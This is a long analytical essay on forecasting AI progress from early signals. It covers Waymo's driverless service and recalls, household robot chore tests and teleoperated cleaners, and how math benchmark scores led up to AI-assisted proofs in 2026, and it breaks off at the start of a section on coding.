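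Waymo is a real business but still a small one. In January 2026, Brooks put its revenue at about $350 million a year. Uber reported about 3.5 billion trips worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, including deliveries, which is more than 500 times Waymo's current rate. Waymo can change the taxi trade in San Francisco or Phoenix, but it has almost no effect on the national economy.

Waymo's safety record is strong. The company compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles in five areas, up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo counts 55 fewer of the serious crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

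The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller advantage in older data. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but did worse than them in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. The cars also had remote staff available, so the figures measure the safety of the whole service rather than the software alone.

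The failures mostly involve unusual situations that people handle easily. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides after cars drove into construction zones, and it recalled about 3,800 cars because some had driven onto flooded roads. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It had been offering them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

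Two recalls followed, apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned driving in closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of the month. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent it.

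### From the first road tests to a public service

Early demonstrations of driverless cars showed what would eventually be possible but gave almost no idea of when. In 1987 Brooks watched the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns present a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007 six driverless vehicles completed DARPA's Urban Challenge, a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google began its driverless car project, which later became Waymo, in January 2009 and hired several people from the leading DARPA teams. Brooks rode in one of its cars on Highway 101 in 2012.

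Public driverless service around Phoenix began in 2020, 33 years after the Munich film, 13 after the Urban Challenge and nearly 12 after Google started work on self-driving cars. The most useful sign came only three years before the service, when Waymo began driverless tests in Phoenix in 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). By then the company trusted its cars enough to take the safety driver out, which is a much harder step than filming a good run.

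Benchmarks were of limited help in predicting progress on driverless taxis. KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, and released in 2012, tests whether software can find cars and pedestrians in images. By 2017, the best programs scored about 90% at finding cars. But a program that recognises every vehicle in a picture may still be unable to respond correctly when a police officer waves it through a red light.

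A better measure came from California, which required companies to report how often a safety driver had to take over. Waymo's average rose from about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2020, the year the Phoenix service opened. The increase was a good sign that a service was coming, but the figures were a poor guide to which company would succeed, since Cruise reported nearly the same average in 2020. Companies also chose where to test and had some freedom over which takeovers to count.

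Brooks thinks such gaps are normal. In his August 2026 essay, he estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, he says, software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes even longer, and reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of deployment. Driverless cars fit this timeline fairly well, but chatbots do not, at least as consumer products, because ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within three years of its launch. It could spread over phones and computers that people already owned, whereas Waymo needs more cars, depots and permission from regulators to expand.

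These delays make embodied tasks harder to use as early signals. A demonstration may come decades before any economic effect, so it gives plenty of warning but doesn't show when the effect will come. The lack of a commercial service is also weak evidence that the technology doesn't work, because some of the delay comes from factories and permits. A paid service is strong evidence that the technology can do that kind of work, and there may still be time to prepare after it opens. Six years after the Phoenix opening, human drivers still provide nearly all taxi rides.

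Driving has been a misleading signal about AI in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that skeptics felt vindicated when Cruise left the streets in late 2023 after an accident. It quotes Brooks warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon. But language models won Olympiad gold in 2025. The accident was about as likely whether or not software was about to improve, so it was almost no evidence on that question (its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

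Waymo's success is weak evidence of what other robots can do. Brooks points out that a car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid robot has about 80 joints and must keep its balance. A car must also avoid touching anything, whereas a robot that washes dishes or helps someone out of bed has to touch things constantly.

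## Household chores as a test for robots

The best-known household test for robots is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which Marcus extended into his cooking task. In 2007 Wozniak predicted that robots would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee (Gunz 2026, *The robot coffee test*). To pass the test that grew out of this remark, a robot must enter a house it has never seen, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients to use, and make the coffee.

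No robot is known to have passed Steve Wozniak's test, though several can make coffee. TechSpot describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, preparing an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes another that works in a busy kitchen. Working in a stranger's house, where the mugs could be in any cupboard, is harder than making the drink. In November 2025, a small play-money market on the question *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* test put the chance of success before 2029 at 56%.

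Like Marcus's cooking task, the coffee test has no minimum number of homes in which the robot must succeed. A robot that made coffee in one home out of fifty would make headlines, but it would be too unreliable to sell.

### Fifteen chores beyond the methods of 2025

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks at the robot company Robust.AI, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 chores that require more dexterity. The chores are divided into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and Holson filmed himself doing them. He had been disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing because he thought people mainly want robots to do their chores.

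Holson chose chores just beyond what robots could then do. The method that worked best was learning from demonstration, in which a person steers a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, then trains a neural network to copy the movements. This had produced the popular videos of robots folding laundry. Holson saw four weaknesses in the method. The person steering could not feel the forces at the robot's wrist, and could make the fingers do little more than open and close. The robot had no sense of touch. Judging from the videos, he guessed that its movements were accurate only to within 1 to 3 cm.

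A robot can fold a towel despite all four, so Holson looked for chores that they would prevent. Using a key takes precision and force, and spreading peanut butter takes a firm grip on a knife. To open a dog-waste bag, he has to slide the plastic between his fingertips, a motion he wasn't sure most robot hands could make.

Holson expected robots to do some bronze tasks within two months, silver and gold ones over the next six, and the hardest after a year or 18 months. The exception was hanging up a dress shirt, which he thought was 3 to 10 years away. To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the chore autonomously and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson did. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds.

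### Physical Intelligence's answer

Robots from the company Physical Intelligence had done most of the remaining chores by 22 December 2025. According to its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company started with a single model, π0.6, which it had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on demonstrations of each chore. Most chores required less than nine hours of new data.

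The table shows where the first list stood when Holson posted his second.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done by IHMC | Self-closing push door: open | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang a dress shirt: open |
| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done in an easier form |
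| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done by Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: done | Peel an orange by hand: open |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 chores. The company itself counts ten, excluding an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, because Holson had ruled out tools. The company also made the task involving keys easier. In Holson's version, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand and the robot must find and align the right key without putting the keys down, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table. For some chores, the company used arms on a fixed base. Holson had intended the chores for robots that move around, but had been undecided about whether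 to require that.

The company's hardware could not do two of the three open tasks, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided. Robot learning had evidently advanced faster than robot hands. The third open task was the self-closing push door, even though a robot had already managed the harder pull door. Perhaps nobody had bothered to film it, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence of what robots could do. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* has since reported that a Chinese company did the orange, key and sock tasks, with less training data and up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence.

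The most useful result for a forecaster is the comparison with an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned this model too, but it completed none of the chores and got 9% of the way through them on average, against 72% for the model based on π0.6. So most of the skill came from the earlier, general training on robots, and a few hours of demonstrations were enough to apply it to a new chore. If that holds more widely, adding each new chore will take fairly little work, and a better general model should improve performance on all of them at once.

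### Whether robots need touch

Holson was wrong about why the chores were hard, much as people had misjudged chess. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had no force sensors. A camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, records the rubber of the gripper bending and the bread flattening under the knife, and the model infers the forces from that. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

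Brooks had made a much stronger claim about touch the same month that Holson posted his list. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies were wasting money by training humanoids on video of human hands. Neural networks learned to handle speech, images and text very well, but in each case engineers first converted the raw signal into a suitable form, which they could do because people had long been recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing for one another. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, so Brooks thinks the networks lack the data they would need.

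He also described how much people feel with their hands. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

This supports Brooks less than it seems to, because she does light the match. Holson's rules would have allowed her 70 seconds, and she needed about 28. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which a robot with only cameras can't, but the video suggests that fingertip touch mainly makes the task faster and easier, rather than making it possible. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks replied that he was not arguing about speed. He thought current approaches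 would not be able to learn the tasks at all.

Taken literally, that claim was wrong for several tasks within three months. Brooks had cited Holson's list in the essay and used two of its chores as examples, the dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Physical Intelligence's robot did the peanut butter task. Wrist cameras are also a partial answer to his argument about data, since they turn some of what a person would feel into pictures, which neural networks already handle well.

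A camera can't guide a robot's hand when the hand is out of view, as in Brooks's example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, telling the objects apart and pulling out the right one. Few of Holson's chores test this. Physical Intelligence had also used demonstrations by people steering robots, whereas Brooks was mainly criticising Tesla and Figure, which planned to rely on video of people. The December results do little to refute his warning that robot hands shown doing one task in a video don't generalise well beyond it.

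Brooks has kept to a prediction he first made in March 2025, that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Because the prediction covers only "deployable" dexterity, a laboratory demonstration cannot disprove it. It may also be hard to disprove with a product, because "pathetic" has no defined threshold.

### One success on video

Physical Intelligence reported that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Holson asked only for a video of one success, and it's worth working out how little that reveals about reliability. Suppose a company films 20 attempts and publishes the best. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time will almost certainly produce a good video. But so will one that succeeds only 20% of the time, with probability

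$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99.$$

The likelihood ratio between the two is about 1, so the video doesn't help distinguish a reliable robot from a poor one. It does help distinguish a poor robot from one that succeeds only by luck, say once in 1,000 tries. Such a robot has about a 2% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, which gives a ratio of about 50. A video of a robot completing a chore is therefore strong evidence that the robot can sometimes do the chore, but almost no evidence that it can do it every day.

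A household robot needs a success rate far above 52%. If it had a 52% chance of completing each of ten daily chores, independently of the others, it would complete all ten on about one day in 700. To fail only once a month at ten chores a day, it would have to fail about once in 300 attempts instead of once in two.

Holson himself warned that a robot that turns a sock inside out on one table might fail on a different table, under different lighting or with a different sock. He estimated that each step towards handling such variety takes about ten times as much data, so two steps would raise nine hours of demonstrations to 900. Physical Intelligence has since worked on this problem, and describes π0.7, the model it released in April 2026, as "a step-change in generalization".

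The results still led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He had expected it to be much longer before even a demonstration of useful work in a human space was plausible. He still expects at least six years because getting from a video to a product is slow, as it was for Waymo.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson set 15 harder tasks. Some are dynamic, such as catching a thrown egg or hammering a nail flush with the wood. Others involve large, awkward objects, such as carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, or putting a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. He added opening a granola bar after his wife, who teaches preschool, told him that children need help with snack packaging. He wrote that robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He also stopped trying to make companies post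 videos at normal speed.

No company is known to have swept this list as Physical Intelligence swept the first. Figure released videos of its robots' dexterity at about the time of Physical Intelligence's win, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Robots have also made beds in competition, which is close to one of the bronze tasks. If the second list is taking robots longer to complete, Holson's new tasks are probably a better estimate of the limits of current methods than his first ones were.

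### Robot cleaners in San Francisco

People in San Francisco can already hire humanoid robots to clean their homes, but human operators control the robots remotely. Tau Robotics announced a pilot programme in July 2026, open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, with robots that cost $50,000 each to make (CBS News, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*). By September the programme had a waiting list (Euronews, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, 2026). At the start of December, a person at a central location still operated each robot, with some help from AI, and the company usually sent two robots to a home (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026).

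A reporter from MIT Technology Review tried Tau's cleaning service, at first without disclosing their affiliation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises the two visits. On the first, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The company blamed heat for shutting down the human pilot's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. One of Tau's founders said the robots can vacuum and mop without human help. For making beds and folding laundry, a pilot performs the motions and the robot copies them.

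Tau now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a one-off visit. San Francisco's minimum wage is a little over $19 an hour, so if a visit lasts an hour, paying two pilots would leave less than $22 of the $60 for transport, repairs and two $50,000 machines. The price makes more sense as a way to collect data. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) reports that Tau sets the price with data collection in mind and keeps video from customers' homes indefinitely to train future models, unless customers ask Tau to delete it.

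Every customer has a different table and different socks, so the cleanings provide the data Holson thought was missing. But Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings by November. At an hour or so each, that is a few hundred hours of recordings, spread over many chores.

Teleoperation could affect cleaners' jobs even if the robots never become autonomous. Tau's pilots sit a few miles from the homes they clean, but pilots in a country with much lower wages could do the same work. This would require robots that a remote operator can steer quickly and cheaply, and Tau's are still slow.

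Counting robots is a poor way to measure how much they do. Robots in Life reports that companies have shipped more than 15,000 humanoids, while factories install more than 500,000 ordinary industrial robots a year. Many humanoids have gone to laboratories, universities, stage shows and trial projects, so a shipment doesn't mean that a robot has taken over anyone's work. At the start of 2026, Marcus predicted that domestic humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" that year, and this looks broadly right.

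### The Beijing games of August 2026

The second World Humanoid Robot Games drew 2,056 robots. The fastest ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Several runners, including the winner, then crashed into a padded barrier, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Staff put out sparking machines with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. In the weightlifting, a robot crashed into the judges' table.

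Some of these robots had been built for a single event, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. The half-marathon in April was even further from ordinary life. Only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, on a course their teams had rehearsed (Scientific American, 2026). A running record shows that motors and balance have improved greatly, but a household robot doesn't need the speed, and it doesn't need the balance if it has wheels.

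The organisers added 21 contests this year in settings such as hotels, factories and homes, which makes the games better evidence than last year's. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) describes robots heating snacks in a makeshift restaurant. They had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were off by more than a minute. In the first household contest, 38 teams tidied a living room, folded clothes, and washed and hung laundry in a flat in Beijing. Partway through, each robot had to stop and bring in a parcel. Tao's *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) explains that if a person stepped in, the whole run counted as remote control and was given half weight.

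The parcel is a good idea because people get interrupted in real homes. Liu Weiliang, a Beijing official, told Xinhua that performance in the contests is evidence of commercial viability. It is some evidence, but a robot that finishes its tasks in a 30-minute contest, with engineers standing by, may still need human help several times a day. Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told AP that the real measure would be humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and generating economic value.

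### From a chore to a product

A robot's success at one chore is a good predictor of success at others. Robots completed Holson's first list quickly because one general model could learn most of the tasks on it. In December 2025, that was reason to expect robots to learn other tabletop jobs within weeks of someone collecting the data. Factories and laundries, where the table and lighting stay the same, should be able to use such skills well before homes can.

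Household chore tests are a poor guide to when a home robot will go on sale. To pass the coffee test, a robot must cope with an unfamiliar house, but it can do so with clumsy hands. Holson's chores require better hands but can be done in a single familiar room. Neither test measures safety or the reliability that a buyer would expect. A walking humanoid stays upright by putting a lot of energy into its legs, which can hit someone hard if it falls. Brooks calculates that doubling a robot's height multiplies the energy by eight, and advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized humanoid. Partly for this reason, Holson prefers robots with arms and a wheeled base.

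The two men's forecasts are now fairly close. Holson's "at least six" years means 2032 or later, while Brooks wrote in 2025 that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. A home robot that made money in 2033 would fit Holson's forecast and seem to refute Brooks's. But Brooks also expects people to start calling wheeled machines with two-fingered grippers "humanoid", so the two men might disagree about whether that robot counted.

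A more useful measure is how many robots one person can look after. Tau needs a pilot for every robot, whereas Waymo has about one remote agent for every 43 cars. Waymo took years of public driving to reach that ratio, and California published self-driving companies' takeover rates during that time. Makers of home robots don't have to publish anything similar. Until they do, the best sign of progress will be a company that sends robots without pilots into unfamiliar homes and charges enough to cover its costs.

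## Mathematics: from test scores to open problems

Progress in mathematics is much easier to follow than progress in household robotics, because AI laboratories publish test scores with almost every new model. The tests range from school competition problems to questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Mathematicians and AI researchers, rather than skeptics, chose most of them.

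MATH, a set of competition problems released in 2021, was the easiest of the tests in this section. The best score rose from 6.9% to 94.8% in about three and a half years. The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder because contestants must write full proofs. A Google DeepMind system came within one point of gold in July 2024, and systems from DeepMind and OpenAI both scored at gold-medal level a year later.

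Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days, with answers that a program can check. When it came out in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2%. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, in October 2025. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the problems, which might have given its models an advantage. But over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI could not see and three of the 28 it could.

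Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 29% (Aigazine, *GPT-5.2 Pro tops FrontierMath leaderboard with 29.2% score*). Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88% on a revised version of Tier 4 (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall in AI mathematics has fallen*, 2026).

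Another test, First Proof, is closer to a mathematician's work. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had encountered in their own research and already solved. The best system answered seven correctly in June. In October the best answered nine, and First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven for $36. Thirty experts graded the answers, so this test depends on human judgment, though mostly about whether a proof is correct.

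### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at Berkeley had released MATH, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks. For MATH they expected about 13% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought even this pace was surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model then scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, almost the level they had forecast for three years later. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he recalled that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

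The forecasters had some reason for caution. The MATH paper had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that larger models alone would not be enough. Minerva was larger, but it also trained on mathematical and scientific text, wrote out its working, and chose the most common of many answers. A trend based on size alone could not capture those improvements. The forecasters were too optimistic about one of the other three benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

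The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so many of its forecasts came after Minerva. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to what AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

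| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave Olympiad gold nearly four times the probability the superforecasters did, although both groups thought it very unlikely. All four results came from better language models, so they are weaker evidence of the experts' skill than they appear. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

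General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors, because the same participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies. By 2024, green hydrogen was more expensive than they had expected, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air had removed less of it.

### Doubts about research

Even after the Olympiad results, many experts doubted that AI would soon do important research. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize Problems. The institute had chosen these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and only one had been solved.

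LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, records the skeptics' reasons in more detail. One mathematician argued that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Another specialist thought AI could use known techniques to get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Others believed that the hardest problems needed new concepts, which language models could not supply.

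The 277 experts in this survey answered in August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad. Their median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some of the early numbers were low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so a proof published in 2026 could not count by 2027.

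In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland used this rule to justify a 2% probability for 2027 but gave 40% for 2030. He took seriously a statement by DeepMind's chief executive that a solution might be a year and a half away. He also cited Moravec's paradox as a reason not to assume that problems people find extremely hard are equally hard for AI.

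### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Six months later AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The Navier–Stokes result came on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, showed that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Scientific American notes an important limitation, which is that the proof relies on an external force on the fluid. The official wording permits this force, but many experts leave it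 out when they think about the problem.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. The company said a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every result, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers completely solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with complete proofs in Lean. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

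One of these papers, from October, proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The closer the zeros are to that line, the less the number of primes below *x* can differ from its usual estimate. The paper showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly $x^{1/2}$. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring factors that grow slowly, the estimate of that count could be off by about 10²¹ under the paper's bound and about 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

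Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the full Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. They released 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers checked that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled it, and several independent programs confirmed each step. These checks leave no serious doubt that the proof is correct, but mathematicians may need years to understand its ideas.

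Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Aaronson described in his November post. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently, but VP ≠ VNP means that no procedure using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

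### How much warning the scores gave

The table counts the months from each test result to the unit distance result in May and the Riemann proof in November.

| Test result | Date | Months before unit distance | Months before Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH | June 2022 | 47 | 53 |
| 95% on MATH | September 2024 | 20 | 26 |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | 10 | 16 |
| 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | October 2025 | 7 | 13 |
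| 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | June 2026 | None | 5 |

At the end of 2024, benchmark scores gave good reason to expect AI to win Olympiad gold soon, but little evidence about its ability to do research. MATH was nearly saturated, while FrontierMath scores had only begun to rise. By late 2025, it was reasonable to expect useful new theorems within a year or so. That is roughly what happened. By the following spring, public models were already proving minor theorems that mathematicians could use, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

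The scores did not show that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in 2026, and hardly anyone inferred that from them. A quarter of the LEAP experts did think there was at least an even chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and the optimists often cited Olympiad gold and FrontierMath. But Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come in 2050. Even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Williams.

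Low scores on hard tests were more useful than high scores on easy ones, but they were also easy to misread. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 important unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. Epoch concluded that breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon", but OpenAI released its 372 results five weeks later.

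These findings fit together better than they seem to. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved about 6% of them completely and made partial progress on a few percent more. Even a 3% success rate would have produced

$$0.03 \times 4{,}000 = 120 \text{ solutions.}$$

The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used a stronger model and different problems, and didn't require every proof to be in Lean. Still, an AI that solves 3% of important open problems can transform a field, even though a household robot with a 3% success rate is useless. It therefore matters more when scores on unsolved problems first rise above zero than when they approach 100%.

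### Why the skill carried over

A theorem needs only one correct proof. As djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, it then stays proven, and others can build on it. A laboratory can therefore run thousands of attempts in parallel and keep the few that work, if it can identify them. Lean can check even proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Contest and research problems also require much the same basic skill of finding a chain of valid steps, although the chains in research can be far longer.

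Mathematicians have also written down most of what they know. The skeptics were partly right that AI works with known techniques, but they underestimated how much those techniques could do. The main contribution of the October paper on the zeta function, by its own account, is making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used a trick from his work. A system that has read nearly everything can find such connections between fields whose specialists rarely talk to one another. It will be clearer whether the Riemann proof contains deeper new concepts once people have digested it.

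Skills that the tests did not reward improved less. In First Proof's October round, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and even the best system often explained its proofs poorly. People also contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpoge spent months guiding Claude from a simpler version of the problem to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Benchmarks that give a model a finished question could not have measured this kind of collaboration.

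### Scientific, strategic and economic weight

These results are obviously important to science but have little immediate practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected the ideas to lead to some eventually. For example, the October theorem about the zeta function guarantees that certain fast tests for prime numbers are always right, but computers can already use randomized versions that are fast and almost never wrong.

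The strategic importance is greater because the same ability can help with AI research and code-breaking. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, since people had named it in advance. The result is strong evidence that AI can reason at length when a program can check each step, but much weaker evidence that AI can run a company or plan a military campaign. It also gave little warning for cryptography, because Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical weaknesses there only 15 days later.

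Little is known about the commercial value of AI mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successes, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is cheap for so much research, but nobody pays for most theorems. Any large revenue will probably come from using the same reasoning to design products or check software, and no company has published that income separately from the rest of its AI business.

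Mathematicians are already reconsidering how their profession works. At a Harvard summit in October, 32 of them called for changes to how universities judge research, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They also urged universities and funding agencies to prioritise training and funding for students and early-career mathematicians, and recognised that many of the changes might mean more work for faculty at first. The summit took place four weeks before the Riemann proof, so the pressure to change has probably grown since.

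## Coding benchmarks, programmers' productivity and AI research

Software resembles mathematics in that a computer can often check whether a program works, which matters for forecasting. But millions of people earn their living by writing code, and AI companies write it to build their next models. Coding scores might therefore be early signs of an economic change, in how much programmers get done, and a strategic one, in the speed of AI research.

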